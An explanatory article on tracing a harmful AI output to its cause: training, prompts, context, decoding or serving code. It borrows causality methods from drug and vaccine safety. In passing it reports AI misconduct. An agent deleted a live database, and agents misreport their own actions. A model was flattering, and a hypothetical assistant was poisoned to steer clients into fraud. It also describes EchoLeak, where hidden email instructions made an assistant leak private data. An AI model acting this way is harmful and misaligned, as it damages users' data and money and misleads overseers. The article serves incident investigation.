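# Attributing a harmful AI output to training, decoding, prompting or context

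## The parts of a deployed model that can cause a harmful output

A large language model is a program that continues text, for example by answering a question. When connected to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, it becomes an AI agent, which can also delete files or send payments. Both uses can do harm, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an agent wipes a company's database. Attributing a harmful output means finding out which part of the system caused it. The seven parts that could have caused it, called layers, are pretraining, fine-tuning, the system prompt, the user's input, other context, decoding and the serving software.

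An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. As of July 2025 there was no consensus definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for those that plausibly could have. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near harm, and Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, stress that its entries are allegations. A definition that includes near harm suits a search for causes, because an agent that tries to wipe a database but lacks the password has gone wrong for much the same reasons as one that succeeds.

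### How a reply comes about

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical case in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that is useful for tracing a reply from start to finish. A financial advisory firm offers its clients an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has standing instructions, a searchable document store, the clients' histories and a tool that executes transactions. Over several weeks, it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. Suppose one of those clients asks where to put some savings.

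Most of what determines the answer happened earlier, when a company trained the model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a broad corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining on billions or trillions of examples, with weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another. Fine-tuning is all later training that changes those weights. Developers show the model worked examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs, such as those people prefer, and penalises others. They save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, during training. The weights are normally fixed by the time the client types a question, so the conversation doesn't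 change them.

Software then assembles the context, which is everything the model reads when it produces an output. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) present when the model generates text. The context opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's input. The client's question is the user input. The other context consists of earlier turns of the conversation, documents from the firm's store, results from tools, and notes that an agent saved for itself.

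The system prompt, the user's messages and outside text such as web pages all reach the model as one long sequence of tokens. Developers train models to rank instructions by origin, with the system prompt above the user and the user above a web page, but this ranking is learned and sometimes fails. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in a document or email for an agent to read.

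The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Decoding is the rule for choosing one token based on those probabilities. The software appends that token to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. If the output is a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context before the model continues.

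The whole process fits in one line:

$$y \sim p_d(y \mid c, \theta)$$

Here $y$ is the output and the sign $\sim$ means "is a random draw from". The term $p_d(y \mid c, \theta)$ is the probability of getting exactly that output, given the context $c$ and the weights $\theta$, when the decoding rule $d$ does the choosing. Because the reply grows token by token, its probability is a product:

$$p_d(y \mid c, \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_d(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}, \theta)$$

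where $y_t$ is token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it and $T$ is the length of the reply. Every token becomes a condition for the next, so an unlucky draw near the start can carry the rest of the answer with it. (For an agent, $c$ also grows along the way, as tool results come in.)

The decoding rule affects whether a model produces a harmful output. Suppose a reply has reached the words "I would put the money into", and the model gives government bonds a probability of 0.90, index funds 0.07 and the fraudulent product 0.03. If the rule always picks the most probable token, the model will never recommend the fraudulent product. If the rule samples in proportion to the probabilities, the model will recommend it to about three clients in a hundred, even though the weights and context are the same for every client. Settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens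 the probabilities, raise or lower that rate.

The serving software, which has no symbol in the formula, is all the code around the model: the programs that load the weights, assemble the context, apply the decoding rule, filter the text and carry out tool calls. (Engineers often call the part that connects an agent to its tools "scaffolding".) Faults in this software can make the $c$, $\theta$ or $d$ that ran differ from what was intended. For example, a bug that cuts off half a document changes $c$ even if nobody edited the prompt.

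### Measuring a harm rate

Because the model samples its output at random, a single transcript shows that the harm was possible, but not whether the assistant recommends the fraud to every client or only three times in a hundred. Investigators therefore measure a harm rate, the share of repeated runs under fixed conditions that produce the harmful output. They estimate it by resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in a recorded conversation, with or without edits. If $k$ of $n$ runs produce the harmful output, the estimate is $k/n$.

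Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, ran each of 1,000 prompts 100 times through two small open models and used a classifier to label the toxic outputs. One prompt, an unfinished sentence about a "band of merry Trump-", produced toxic text in 27 of 100 runs on a Llama model and 3 of 100 on OLMo. With 100 runs each, the 95% intervals are about 19% to 36% and 1% to 8%, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Since both models received the same prompt, the difference came from the model.

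The same reasoning applies to whole sessions of an agent's work. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the situation offline and ran current models in it repeatedly. The models wiped the data in about half of the sessions, so someone who ran the reconstruction only once would have had about an even chance of concluding that the report was wrong. A short series of harmless runs is also weak evidence. Wang and colleagues note that 15 runs without harm are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and 30 runs with a rate of up to 11%.

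A harm rate also depends on how the investigator decides what counts as harm. Goethals and colleagues used a classifier, which makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues used a program to inspect the files, records and sent mail at the end of each session, and disregarded the agents' own accounts because agents misreport what they have done. Investigators should also exclude the output that started the investigation from the count, because including it pushes the estimate up.

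Holding conditions fixed is difficult. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what a replay may depend on besides the text of the conversation: the model version, preprocessing, the decoding settings, the random seed, the state of the document store and the tools, and any routing of requests between models. A provider can update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation without telling anyone, in which case resampling measures the harm rate of a different system from the one that produced the harmful output.

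### Who controls each layer, and who can look inside

One party rarely controls all the layers. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds it into a product, as when one company runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. Many developers also deploy their own models. The user types the request. Third parties are everyone else whose words or tools enter the context, such as the author of a web page or the sender of an email.

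The parties differ in what they can see as well as in what they control. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the training records, and normally only the developer has it. Grey-box access, which a deployer usually has, covers the deployment's logs, prompts, document stores and records of tool calls. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and a regulator called in after a harmful output often starts with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that outsiders get more access only if the developer allows it.

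| Layer | In the formula | Who usually controls it | Who can inspect it | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $\theta$ | Developer | Developer; for downloadable models, anyone can examine the weights, though seldom the data | Filter the data and retrain |
| Fine-tuning | $\theta$ | Developer, or a deployer that trains the model further | Whoever ran the training | Train again, or return to an earlier checkpoint |
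| System prompt | $c$ | Deployer, or developer in its own products | Its writer, and whoever holds the logs | Edit the prompt |
| User input | $c$ | User | User, and whoever holds the logs | Warn or ban the user; filter requests |
| Other context | $c$ | Deployer, user and third parties | Deployer, if it logged what the model read | Clean the document store; restrict tools |
| Decoding | $d$ | Developer, or deployer where the settings are open to it | Whoever runs the model | Change the settings |
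| Serving software | Whether $c$, $\theta$ and $d$ are as intended | Whoever hosts the model, and the deployer for its own code | The same parties | Fix the bug or restore the old version |

The assembled context is lost after the request unless somebody logged it, while the weights and training data last for years, held by the only party that can inspect them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage rules, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers the option of having nothing stored.

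In the invented case of the advisory firm, three investigators reach different findings. The developer uses training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training examples made an output more likely, and traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm can show that the suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour alone. The regulator sees the harmful pattern but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from the inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade these findings as high, medium and low confidence, respectively. The order is plausible, but "high" looks generous, since they also warn that attribution methods are approximate in large models and do not prove a cause.

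### Why the layer matters

Three real cases collected by Ezell and colleagues called for different repairs. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change in the system prompt. In the EchoLeak attack, which researchers found and reported, an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant give away private data. A better system prompt might have masked GPT-4o's flattery, but the tendency would have stayed in the weights. For Grok, reversing the system prompt change would have been less expensive than retraining the model.

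A wrong attribution leads to the wrong repair. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), responders may blame a user's instruction when the decisive input was untrustworthy data from a tool, typically because the incident record holds only the final answer. Banning that user would not fix the tool, which could cause the same problem for the next user. Misattribution can also affect a whole class of incidents. Of the 72 cases of real-world harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued, 62 involved no attacker. The agents were doing their assigned task and ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite that shared the live database. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped in those cases, because they search for planted instructions and there were none. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that humans keep control of assigning causes, because that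 decision determines whether an engineer rewrites a prompt, repairs a tool or retrains a model.

### Cause and blame

Calling a layer a cause is a claim about what would have happened without it. Blame is a judgement on a person or an organisation, and it also depends on things like what they intended and could have foreseen. Legal liability, under its own rules, generally requires that the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct (a "but-for" cause), but this alone is not enough to establish liability.

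Even without training, people distinguish how much a party's actions affected an outcome from how much that party is to blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user ordered it to make money that way. Participants' estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the user's part did not differ detectably from their estimates without the AI's part. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, the same people gave the user 87 and the AI 47. Their ratings of how far each party "caused" the outcome were 82 for the user and 62 for the AI, a smaller gap than for blame but a larger one than for the likelihood estimates. This suggests that people partly mean blame when they say "caused", so an investigator who asks colleagues what caused an incident may get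 an answer that is partly about fault.

Aviation rules separate finding the cause of an accident from assigning blame. Investigations under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, exist solely to prevent further accidents, and Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that they do not apportion blame or liability. The same separation suits AI incidents. A user's message can be a cause of a harmful output even if the user did nothing wrong, and a developer may be at fault for keeping no logs even if its training of the model did not contribute to the harm.

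The remaining question is factual and asks which layers raised the harm rate, by how much, and how sure an investigator can be, given one recorded harmful output and whatever access they have. Another question is whether public databases of AI incidents hold enough information for outsiders to answer the first. Drug safety has long faced a similar problem, because patients who fall ill after taking a medicine might have fallen ill anyway.

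## How drug safety judges whether a medicine caused a reaction

A 30-year-old man with viral meningitis developed a rash in a public hospital in São Paulo state, Brazil. He was taking the antibiotic ceftriaxone, the painkiller ketoprofen and the antiviral aciclovir. All three drugs can cause a rash, as can many viruses. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compares methods of deciding whether a drug caused an illness, using 24 reports that include a report of his case.

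In drug safety, an adverse event is any harm that follows treatment, and an adverse drug reaction is one that the drug caused. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) explained in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* that the two are hard to tell apart because few reactions have signs that only a drug could produce, and other possible causes are usually present, including the illness being treated.

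A reaction that follows a medicine wasn't necessarily caused by it. In October 2006, Israel temporarily halted its influenza vaccination campaign after four elderly people died following their injections. Investigators found that 10 to 20 of every 100,000 vaccinated people of that age would normally die within a week by coincidence. The World Health Organization's manual *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019), which describes the case, distinguishes two questions. "Can it?" is whether a vaccine can cause a given kind of event, judged across populations, and "Did it?" is whether it caused the event in one patient. The answer to "Did it?" depends partly on the answer to "Can it?", so a verdict can change without any new information about the patient. Before 2010, assessors would have called a case of narcolepsy after the influenza vaccine Pandemrix coincidental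 or indeterminate. Researchers then established a link, and the same case would now count as a likely reaction to the vaccine.

Doctors can get more evidence by changing the treatment. A dechallenge means stopping the suspected drug to see whether the event stops or eases. A rechallenge means giving the drug again to see whether the event returns. An event that fades after a dechallenge might have faded anyway, as most rashes do, and a permanent injury does not improve even if the drug caused it. An event that returns after a rechallenge is stronger evidence, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. WHO cites a patient who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, three times, each within weeks of a tetanus vaccination. But doctors are reluctant to repeat a drug that may have nearly killed someone, so this test is often missing in the most serious cases.

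A 2008 review found 34 methods for combining such evidence and sorted them into three families: overall judgement by experts, algorithms (questionnaires with scores or branches) and Bayesian calculation (cited in Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017, *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*).

### Expert judgement in fixed categories

In the simplest method, called global introspection, an expert reads the case file and gives a verdict. The best-known version is the WHO-UMC system, in which the assessor picks one of six categories. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden developed it for single reports in consultation with WHO's international drug monitoring programme, according to the centre's *Clinical assessment*.

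| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; disease and other drugs cannot explain the event; plausible response to withdrawal; a specific disorder or recognised drug effect; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing; disease and other drugs are unlikely explanations; reasonable response to withdrawal; no rechallenge required |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear |
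| Unlikely | Timing makes a connection improbable; disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation |
| Conditional or unclassified | The assessor needs more data, or is still examining new data |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete or verify it |

For the man in São Paulo, "possible" looks right for each of the three drugs, since the other two or the virus could explain the rash. The system leaves the assessor to interpret words such as "plausible" and "reasonable", and Mouton and colleagues note that its guidelines are deliberately not explicit. The system's last two categories keep poorly documented cases separate from doubtful ones.

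### The Naranjo questionnaire

Naranjo and colleagues tried to reduce the role of personal judgement by breaking the verdict into ten questions, with fixed points for each answer. The weights and cut-offs here follow LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health reference on drug-induced liver injury.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
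| 2. Did the event appear after the patient received the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist (a substance that blocks the drug's effect)? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient received the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Are there other causes that could have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 6. Did it reappear when the patient received a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
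| 7. Did tests find the drug in the blood or other fluids at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was it more severe at a higher dose, or less severe at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had this drug, or one like it, affected the patient in a similar way before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence that the event occurred? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The total can run from −4 to +13. A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

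Suppose the man's doctors stopped all three drugs on the same day, the rash faded, and a nurse had described it in the notes. Ceftriaxone gets 1 point because rashes are a known reaction to it, 2 for timing, 1 for the improvement and 1 for the nurse's record. It loses 1 because there are other possible causes. The total is 4, or "possible". Ketoprofen and aciclovir also get 4. When a patient takes several drugs, Naranjo and colleagues advise scoring each one and treating the highest scorer as the most likely cause, but this doesn't resolve a three-way tie. If the doctors had ruled out the virus and the other two drugs, ceftriaxone would have gained 2 points on question 5 instead of losing 1, for a total of 7, or "probable".

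The scoring can produce odd results. An event that merely followed the drug and has another known explanation scores 2 − 1 = 1, which still counts as "possible". A case without a rechallenge or a placebo test can score at most 10 points, and it needs nearly all of them to count as "definite". According to LiverTox, the rater may answer "yes" to question 4 without a rechallenge if the drug is well known to cause the reaction and giving it again would be unethical. This adds 2 points for a test that nobody performed, based on knowledge already counted in question 1.

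In six of the ten questions, "no" and "don't know" both score 0, so the total cannot show whether a dechallenge failed or never took place. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) ran into this problem in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, when they studied children admitted to hospital with suspected reactions. Some had repeated bouts of fever with a low white-cell count during chemotherapy. All the investigators considered these cases definite reactions, but so many answers were "unknown" that the scores fell short of the 9 needed for "definite". They also point out that nobody has justified the weights or the cut-offs.

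### The Liverpool flowchart

Gallagher and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire as a flowchart without points. The rater considers the timing of the event, then whether it improved after the drug was withdrawn, then how likely it is that an underlying disease caused it. If disease is an unlikely cause, the case is "definite" if there was a positive rechallenge or the same patient had an earlier episode with the same drug. If there was neither, the case is "probable" if others have already reported the reaction. If the rater thinks disease is a likely cause, or is unsure, they must find objective evidence of how the drug did the harm, such as an excessive drug level. Without that evidence, the case is "possible".

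At the withdrawal step, a rater can choose "unassessable", an answer that Naranjo's scale lacks, when the patient received the drug only once (a vaccine), takes it intermittently (chemotherapy) or cannot safely stop it (a drug that suppresses the immune system). This answer leads down the same branch as "yes", so a drug isn't treated as less suspect because withdrawal couldn't be assessed, but the later steps can't distinguish this case from a successful dechallenge. Mouton and colleagues found that their raters did not know what to answer when doctors could have stopped the drug but had not.

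A flowchart also discards information. A rater who is unsure whether disease caused the event never reaches the question about rechallenge, even if the patient had a positive one. About half of the assessments by Mouton and colleagues that got past the opening question left out both rechallenge and earlier reactions.

### Bayesian calculation

A Bayesian method replaces categories and points with probabilities. The assessor starts with the odds of one explanation against another before looking at the details of the case (the prior odds). Each finding then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. For ceftriaxone ($C$) against ketoprofen ($K$), with two findings $e_1$ and $e_2$:

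$$\frac{P(C \mid e_1, e_2)}{P(K \mid e_1, e_2)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(K)} \times \frac{P(e_1 \mid C)}{P(e_1 \mid K)} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid C)}{P(e_2 \mid K)}$$

Varallo and colleagues list rashes in 1% of patients on ceftriaxone and 9% of those on ketoprofen, so the prior odds that ceftriaxone rather than ketoprofen caused the rash are 1 to 9. The rest of this calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose the rash began the day after the man's first dose of ceftriaxone, when he had been on ketoprofen for ten days. If 30% of ceftriaxone rashes start that early and 5% of ketoprofen rashes start that late, the likelihood ratio is 6. His doctors then stopped only the ceftriaxone, and the rash faded within three days. If 60% of ceftriaxone rashes fade that quickly after the drug is stopped, and 20% of ketoprofen rashes do so while the patient keeps taking ketoprofen, the likelihood ratio for this second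 piece of evidence is 3.

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 6 \times 3 = 2$$

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of ceftriaxone, or a probability of 67% if there are no other possible explanations. A full assessment would include aciclovir and the virus. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent given the cause. Otherwise the assessor counts some of the evidence twice.

In a Bayesian calculation, the value of a dechallenge, which means stopping the drug to see whether the patient improves, depends on how often the event would fade anyway. If rashes caused by the drug and rashes with other causes faded equally often, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the improvement would not be evidence either way, yet it always scores 1 point on the Naranjo scale. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition, so a scored questionnaire can be read as a rough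 Bayesian calculation that uses the same weights for every drug and illness. A proper calculation needs figures for the particular drug and event, which may not exist for a new or rare reaction.

### How often assessors agree

Two people who assess the same case should reach the same verdict. Researchers measure this with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

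$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree, and $P_c$ is the share expected by chance. In one part of the study by Mouton and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed on 34 of 48 cases, or 71%. Given how often the raters used each category, they would have agreed on about 26% of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.71 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 0.61.

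| Study | Raters and cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 6 raters, 63 published cases | Expert judgement 0.21–0.37; Naranjo 0.69–0.86 (range over pairs of raters) |
| Gallagher and colleagues, first set | 7 raters, 40 hospital cases | Liverpool 0.48; Naranjo 0.45 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, published reports | Same 7 raters, 37 cases | Liverpool 0.43 |
| Gallagher and colleagues, new set | Same 7 raters, 40 hospital cases | Liverpool 0.60; Naranjo 0.44 |
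| Mouton and colleagues | 4 raters, 48 drug-event pairs | WHO-UMC 0.61; Liverpool 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 4 raters, 44 cases, ten methods | WHO-UMC 0.36; Liverpool 0.29; Naranjo 0.20; lowest 0.15 |

In the 1981 study, two physicians and four pharmacists first judged the cases using conventional definitions of "definite", "probable" and so on. Six weeks later they judged the same cases in a new order, using the Naranjo scale, and agreement rose sharply. Agreement remained high in a third round about four months after that. But the cases came from leading medical journals, which tend to publish well-documented ones. Mouton and colleagues cite two later studies in which the scale produced no better agreement than expert judgement.

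The Liverpool tool developed in a similar way. The seven raters in the study by Gallagher and colleagues had designed the tool and revised it repeatedly after discussing their disagreements. An intermediate version produced a kappa of only 0.27 on ten children's cases and 0.13 on ten adults' cases. The researchers could not explain why the final version did better on the new set of cases than on the first, though practice may have helped.

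Mouton and colleagues ran a fairer test in South Africa, using four raters who had no part in designing either method. For each case, two raters were randomly assigned to the Liverpool tool, which is a flowchart, and the other two to the WHO-UMC system, which relies on expert judgement. Raters agreed much less when they used the flowchart. The sample was small, with 95% intervals for agreement of 0.43 to 0.80 for WHO-UMC and 0.07 to 0.46 for Liverpool, and the raters were already used to judging cases without a flowchart. Still, the study makes it hard to maintain that a more explicit procedure reliably makes people agree.

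In the study by Varallo and colleagues, the raters were a hospital pharmacist and three pharmacy students with 12 hours of training. None of the ten methods scored above 0.36. The raters' inexperience probably explains some of the low scores, but many hospitals also work with routine reports and staff with modest training.

Much of the disagreement is about whether something other than the drug could have caused the event. In 1981, the raters differed most on this question, and pharmacists were more inclined than physicians to answer "don't know". In South Africa, one of the main disagreements was over how likely an underlying disease was, and doctors' odds of rating that likelihood as low were about five times those of pharmacists. A questionnaire can standardise the wording of such questions, but answering them still takes medical judgement.

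A narrower scale can help. The Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM) covers only liver injury, so it can't be used for other reactions such as a rash. According to LiverTox, the Naranjo scale gives too little weight to the exact time to onset, the speed of recovery and a list of specific diagnoses to exclude, which matter most in liver cases. LiverTox cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers assessed 225 suspected liver reactions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 with RUCAM and 0.17 with Naranjo.

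### Agreement is not accuracy

Gallagher and colleagues found almost the same kappa for the Liverpool tool and the Naranjo scale on their first 40 cases, 0.48 and 0.45. But the same seven people, assessing the same children, chose "definite" in 125 of 280 assessments with the Liverpool tool and in 8 of 280 with Naranjo. The two tools cannot both be right about how strong the evidence was, and kappa cannot show which is closer because it measures only agreement between assessors.

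Naranjo and colleagues wrote that observers might agree with one another but "they could also all be wrong". To check a verdict, someone would have to know what would have happened to the same patient, over the same days, without the drug, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore use expert opinion as a substitute for the truth. The 1981 study compared its raters with a panel of three experts, all of whom had helped write the scale. Varallo and colleagues treated the pharmacist's answers as the standard for the students. Both comparisons measure how closely people match an expert, although the scales were supposed to improve on experts' unaided judgement.

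A few reactions leave direct proof of their cause. Japanese doctors suspected a combined vaccine containing live mumps virus in at least 311 cases of meningitis, and found the vaccine strain in the spinal fluid of 96 of those patients. Cases with such proof, which WHO counts as definitive, could in principle be used to test a scale, but they would be unrepresentative because most drugs leave no such evidence.

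Assessors can agree closely because their method ignores evidence. In the study by Varallo and colleagues, one of the two methods with the highest kappa was a minimal one from 1984, built around whether the patient's condition could explain the reaction instead. They advise against it because it may attribute too many reactions to the drug. Mouton and colleagues raise a related objection, that disagreement between experts is useful information about how uncertain a case is, and a method that suppresses disagreement hides that uncertainty.

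### When two drugs act together

All these methods assess one suspected drug at a time, so they work badly for interactions, in which one drug changes the effect of another. For example, a patient who has taken the blood thinner warfarin for years without trouble may start to bleed a few days after beginning an antibiotic that slows the body's removal of warfarin. Stopping either drug could stop the bleeding, so each would get the Naranjo scale's point for a dechallenge. Each could also lose a point if the rater counted the other as an alternative cause. Neither score would show that the bleeding came from the interaction between the two drugs.

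Horn, Hansten and Chan (2007), in *Proposal for a New Tool to Evaluate Drug Interaction Cases*, designed the Drug Interaction Probability Scale for such cases. It gives the two drugs different roles. The object drug is the one whose effect changes (warfarin), and the precipitant drug is the one that changes it (the antibiotic). The rater again answers ten questions:

1. Are there credible earlier reports of this interaction in humans?
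2. Does the event fit what is known of how the precipitant drug interacts?
3. Does it fit what is known of the object drug?
4. Does it fit the expected time course?
5. Did it stop when the patient gave up the precipitant drug and continued the object drug unchanged?
6. Did it return when the patient resumed the precipitant drug, still taking the object drug?
7. Are there reasonable alternative causes?
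8. Was the concentration of the object drug in the blood consistent with an interaction?
9. Did other objective evidence confirm the effect on the object drug?
10. Did the effect grow or shrink with the dose of the precipitant drug?

*Novel Method for Early Prediction of Clinically Significant Drug–Drug Interactions*, which applied the scale to newborns in intensive care, rates more than 8 points as "highly probable", 5 to 8 as "probable", 2 to 4 as "possible" and fewer than 2 as "doubtful". A case can rate as "probable" without a rechallenge. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* reproduces a completed form that scored 6 points with the rechallenge question marked "unknown".

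The important change is in questions 5 and 6, where the patient stops and restarts one drug while the other stays constant. A positive result does not prove an interaction, because bleeding caused by the antibiotic alone would also have stopped when the patient gave up the antibiotic. To distinguish the two, a doctor would have to stop the warfarin and see whether the antibiotic still causes bleeding, but no question covers that test. The scale relies instead on pharmacology, above all on the blood level of the object drug, here warfarin. An unusually high level would point to an interaction, because an antibiotic could cause bleeding by itself without raising it.

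### Sorting vaccine cases by kind of cause

A reaction after vaccination can come from the vaccine itself, a defective batch, a nurse's use of the wrong diluent, or fear, which can make a teenager faint. Varallo and colleagues criticize drug causality methods for neglecting or mishandling medication errors and product quality defects. The WHO manual's classification has a separate class for each.

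| Class | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Reaction to the vaccine product itself | Follow the country's protocol for confirmed reactions |
| A2 | Reaction to a quality defect in the vaccine or the device supplied with it | Trace the batch; tell the regulator and the licence holder |
| A3 | Error in handling, prescribing or giving the vaccine | Train staff |
| A4 | Anxiety or stress about the vaccination | Provide a calm setting; reassure patients and families |
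| B1 | Timing fits, but the evidence of causation is insufficient | Keep the case on record as a possible signal of a new reaction |
| B2 | The evidence points both ways | Seek further information or expertise |
| C | Coincidence: something other than the vaccination caused the event | Inform the patient, family and community |
| Unclassifiable | Essential information is missing | State what is missing and try to obtain it |

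Assessors first check that the case is eligible, which requires a completed investigation, a valid diagnosis and a named vaccine given before the event. They then complete a four-part checklist: strong evidence for other causes, known links with the vaccine or the vaccination (and whether the event fell in the period of raised risk), strong evidence against a link, and other factors such as the patient's history. They must complete all four parts even if an early one seems decisive. An algorithm then uses the answers to classify the case.

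Two cases in the manual show how comparing people who received different batches, or the same batch in different places, helps investigators separate a product's effects from those of its surroundings. Examining a single patient could not have provided this evidence. In Singapore, 3.16 per 1,000 children vaccinated in 2011 with one brand of tuberculosis vaccine developed pus-filled lymph nodes, compared with 0.71 to 0.85 per 1,000 in 2009, 2010 and 2012. Investigators ruled out the injection technique and the children's characteristics, and concluded that the likely cause was a batch problem at the manufacturer (A2). In Melbourne in 2007, 720 schoolgirls received a vaccine against human papillomavirus, and within two hours 26 of them were in the sick bay with dizziness, fainting and similar complaints. Doctors found no physical cause, and the same batch had produced no such reports elsewhere,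 so investigators attributed the outbreak to stress (A4).

The scheme is weaker when causes combine. Assessors consider one vaccine and one diagnosis at a time, and they count a confirmed alternative cause strongly against the vaccine, even though the two may have acted together. For example, a vaccine can cause a fever that triggers a seizure in a child prone to seizures. WHO discusses these seizures under reactions to the product but acknowledges that they require both the fever and the child's predisposition. If assessors reach more than one conclusion about a case, they must rank them and choose the most likely.

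Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that often has a genetic cause, fits even less well. Vaccination may bring on the first seizures earlier in a child whose mutation would have led to the disease anyway. None of the classes describes a vaccine that affects when an illness begins but not whether the child develops it.

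## What it means to say that one layer caused an output

Under the usual test for a cause, the "but for" test from liability law, something caused an effect if the effect would not have happened without it. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator can remove the suspected cause and run the program again to see whether the harm recurs. But a language model usually draws its output at random, so harm that disappears after the removal might also have disappeared on a rerun with nothing changed. The investigator therefore has to estimate the probability that the harm would have happened without the suspected cause.

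Consider an invented case. A clinic runs a chatbot on another company's model. Within one week, the developer releases a new fine-tune of the model and the clinic rewrites its system prompt. A few days later, the chatbot tells a patient to stop taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Stopping it without medical advice can lead to a stroke. An investigator resamples the patient's conversation many times under each combination of old and new versions, and finds these harm rates:

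| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old fine-tune | 1% | 5% |
| New fine-tune | 4% | 40% |

### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, gave the "but for" test a probabilistic form called the probability of necessity (PN). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as

$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\ Y = \text{true})$$

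where $X$ is whether the suspect was present, $Y$ is whether the harm occurred, and $Y_{x'}$ is whether the harm would have occurred if the suspect had been absent. In words, PN is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the suspect, given that the suspect was there and the harm did happen.

Nobody can observe the same reply both with and without the new prompt, so investigators cannot measure PN directly. They can measure harm rates, and from those they can compute the excess fraction:

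$$\text{excess fraction} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{with}}}$$

This is (40 − 4) / 40, or 90%, for the new prompt when the new fine-tune is in place, and (40 − 5) / 40, or 87.5%, for the new fine-tune when the new prompt is in place.

Tian and Pearl prove that the excess fraction equals PN under two assumptions. The first is no confounding, which means that nothing affects both the harm and whether the suspect is present. The second is monotonicity, which means that the suspect never prevents a harm that would have happened without it.

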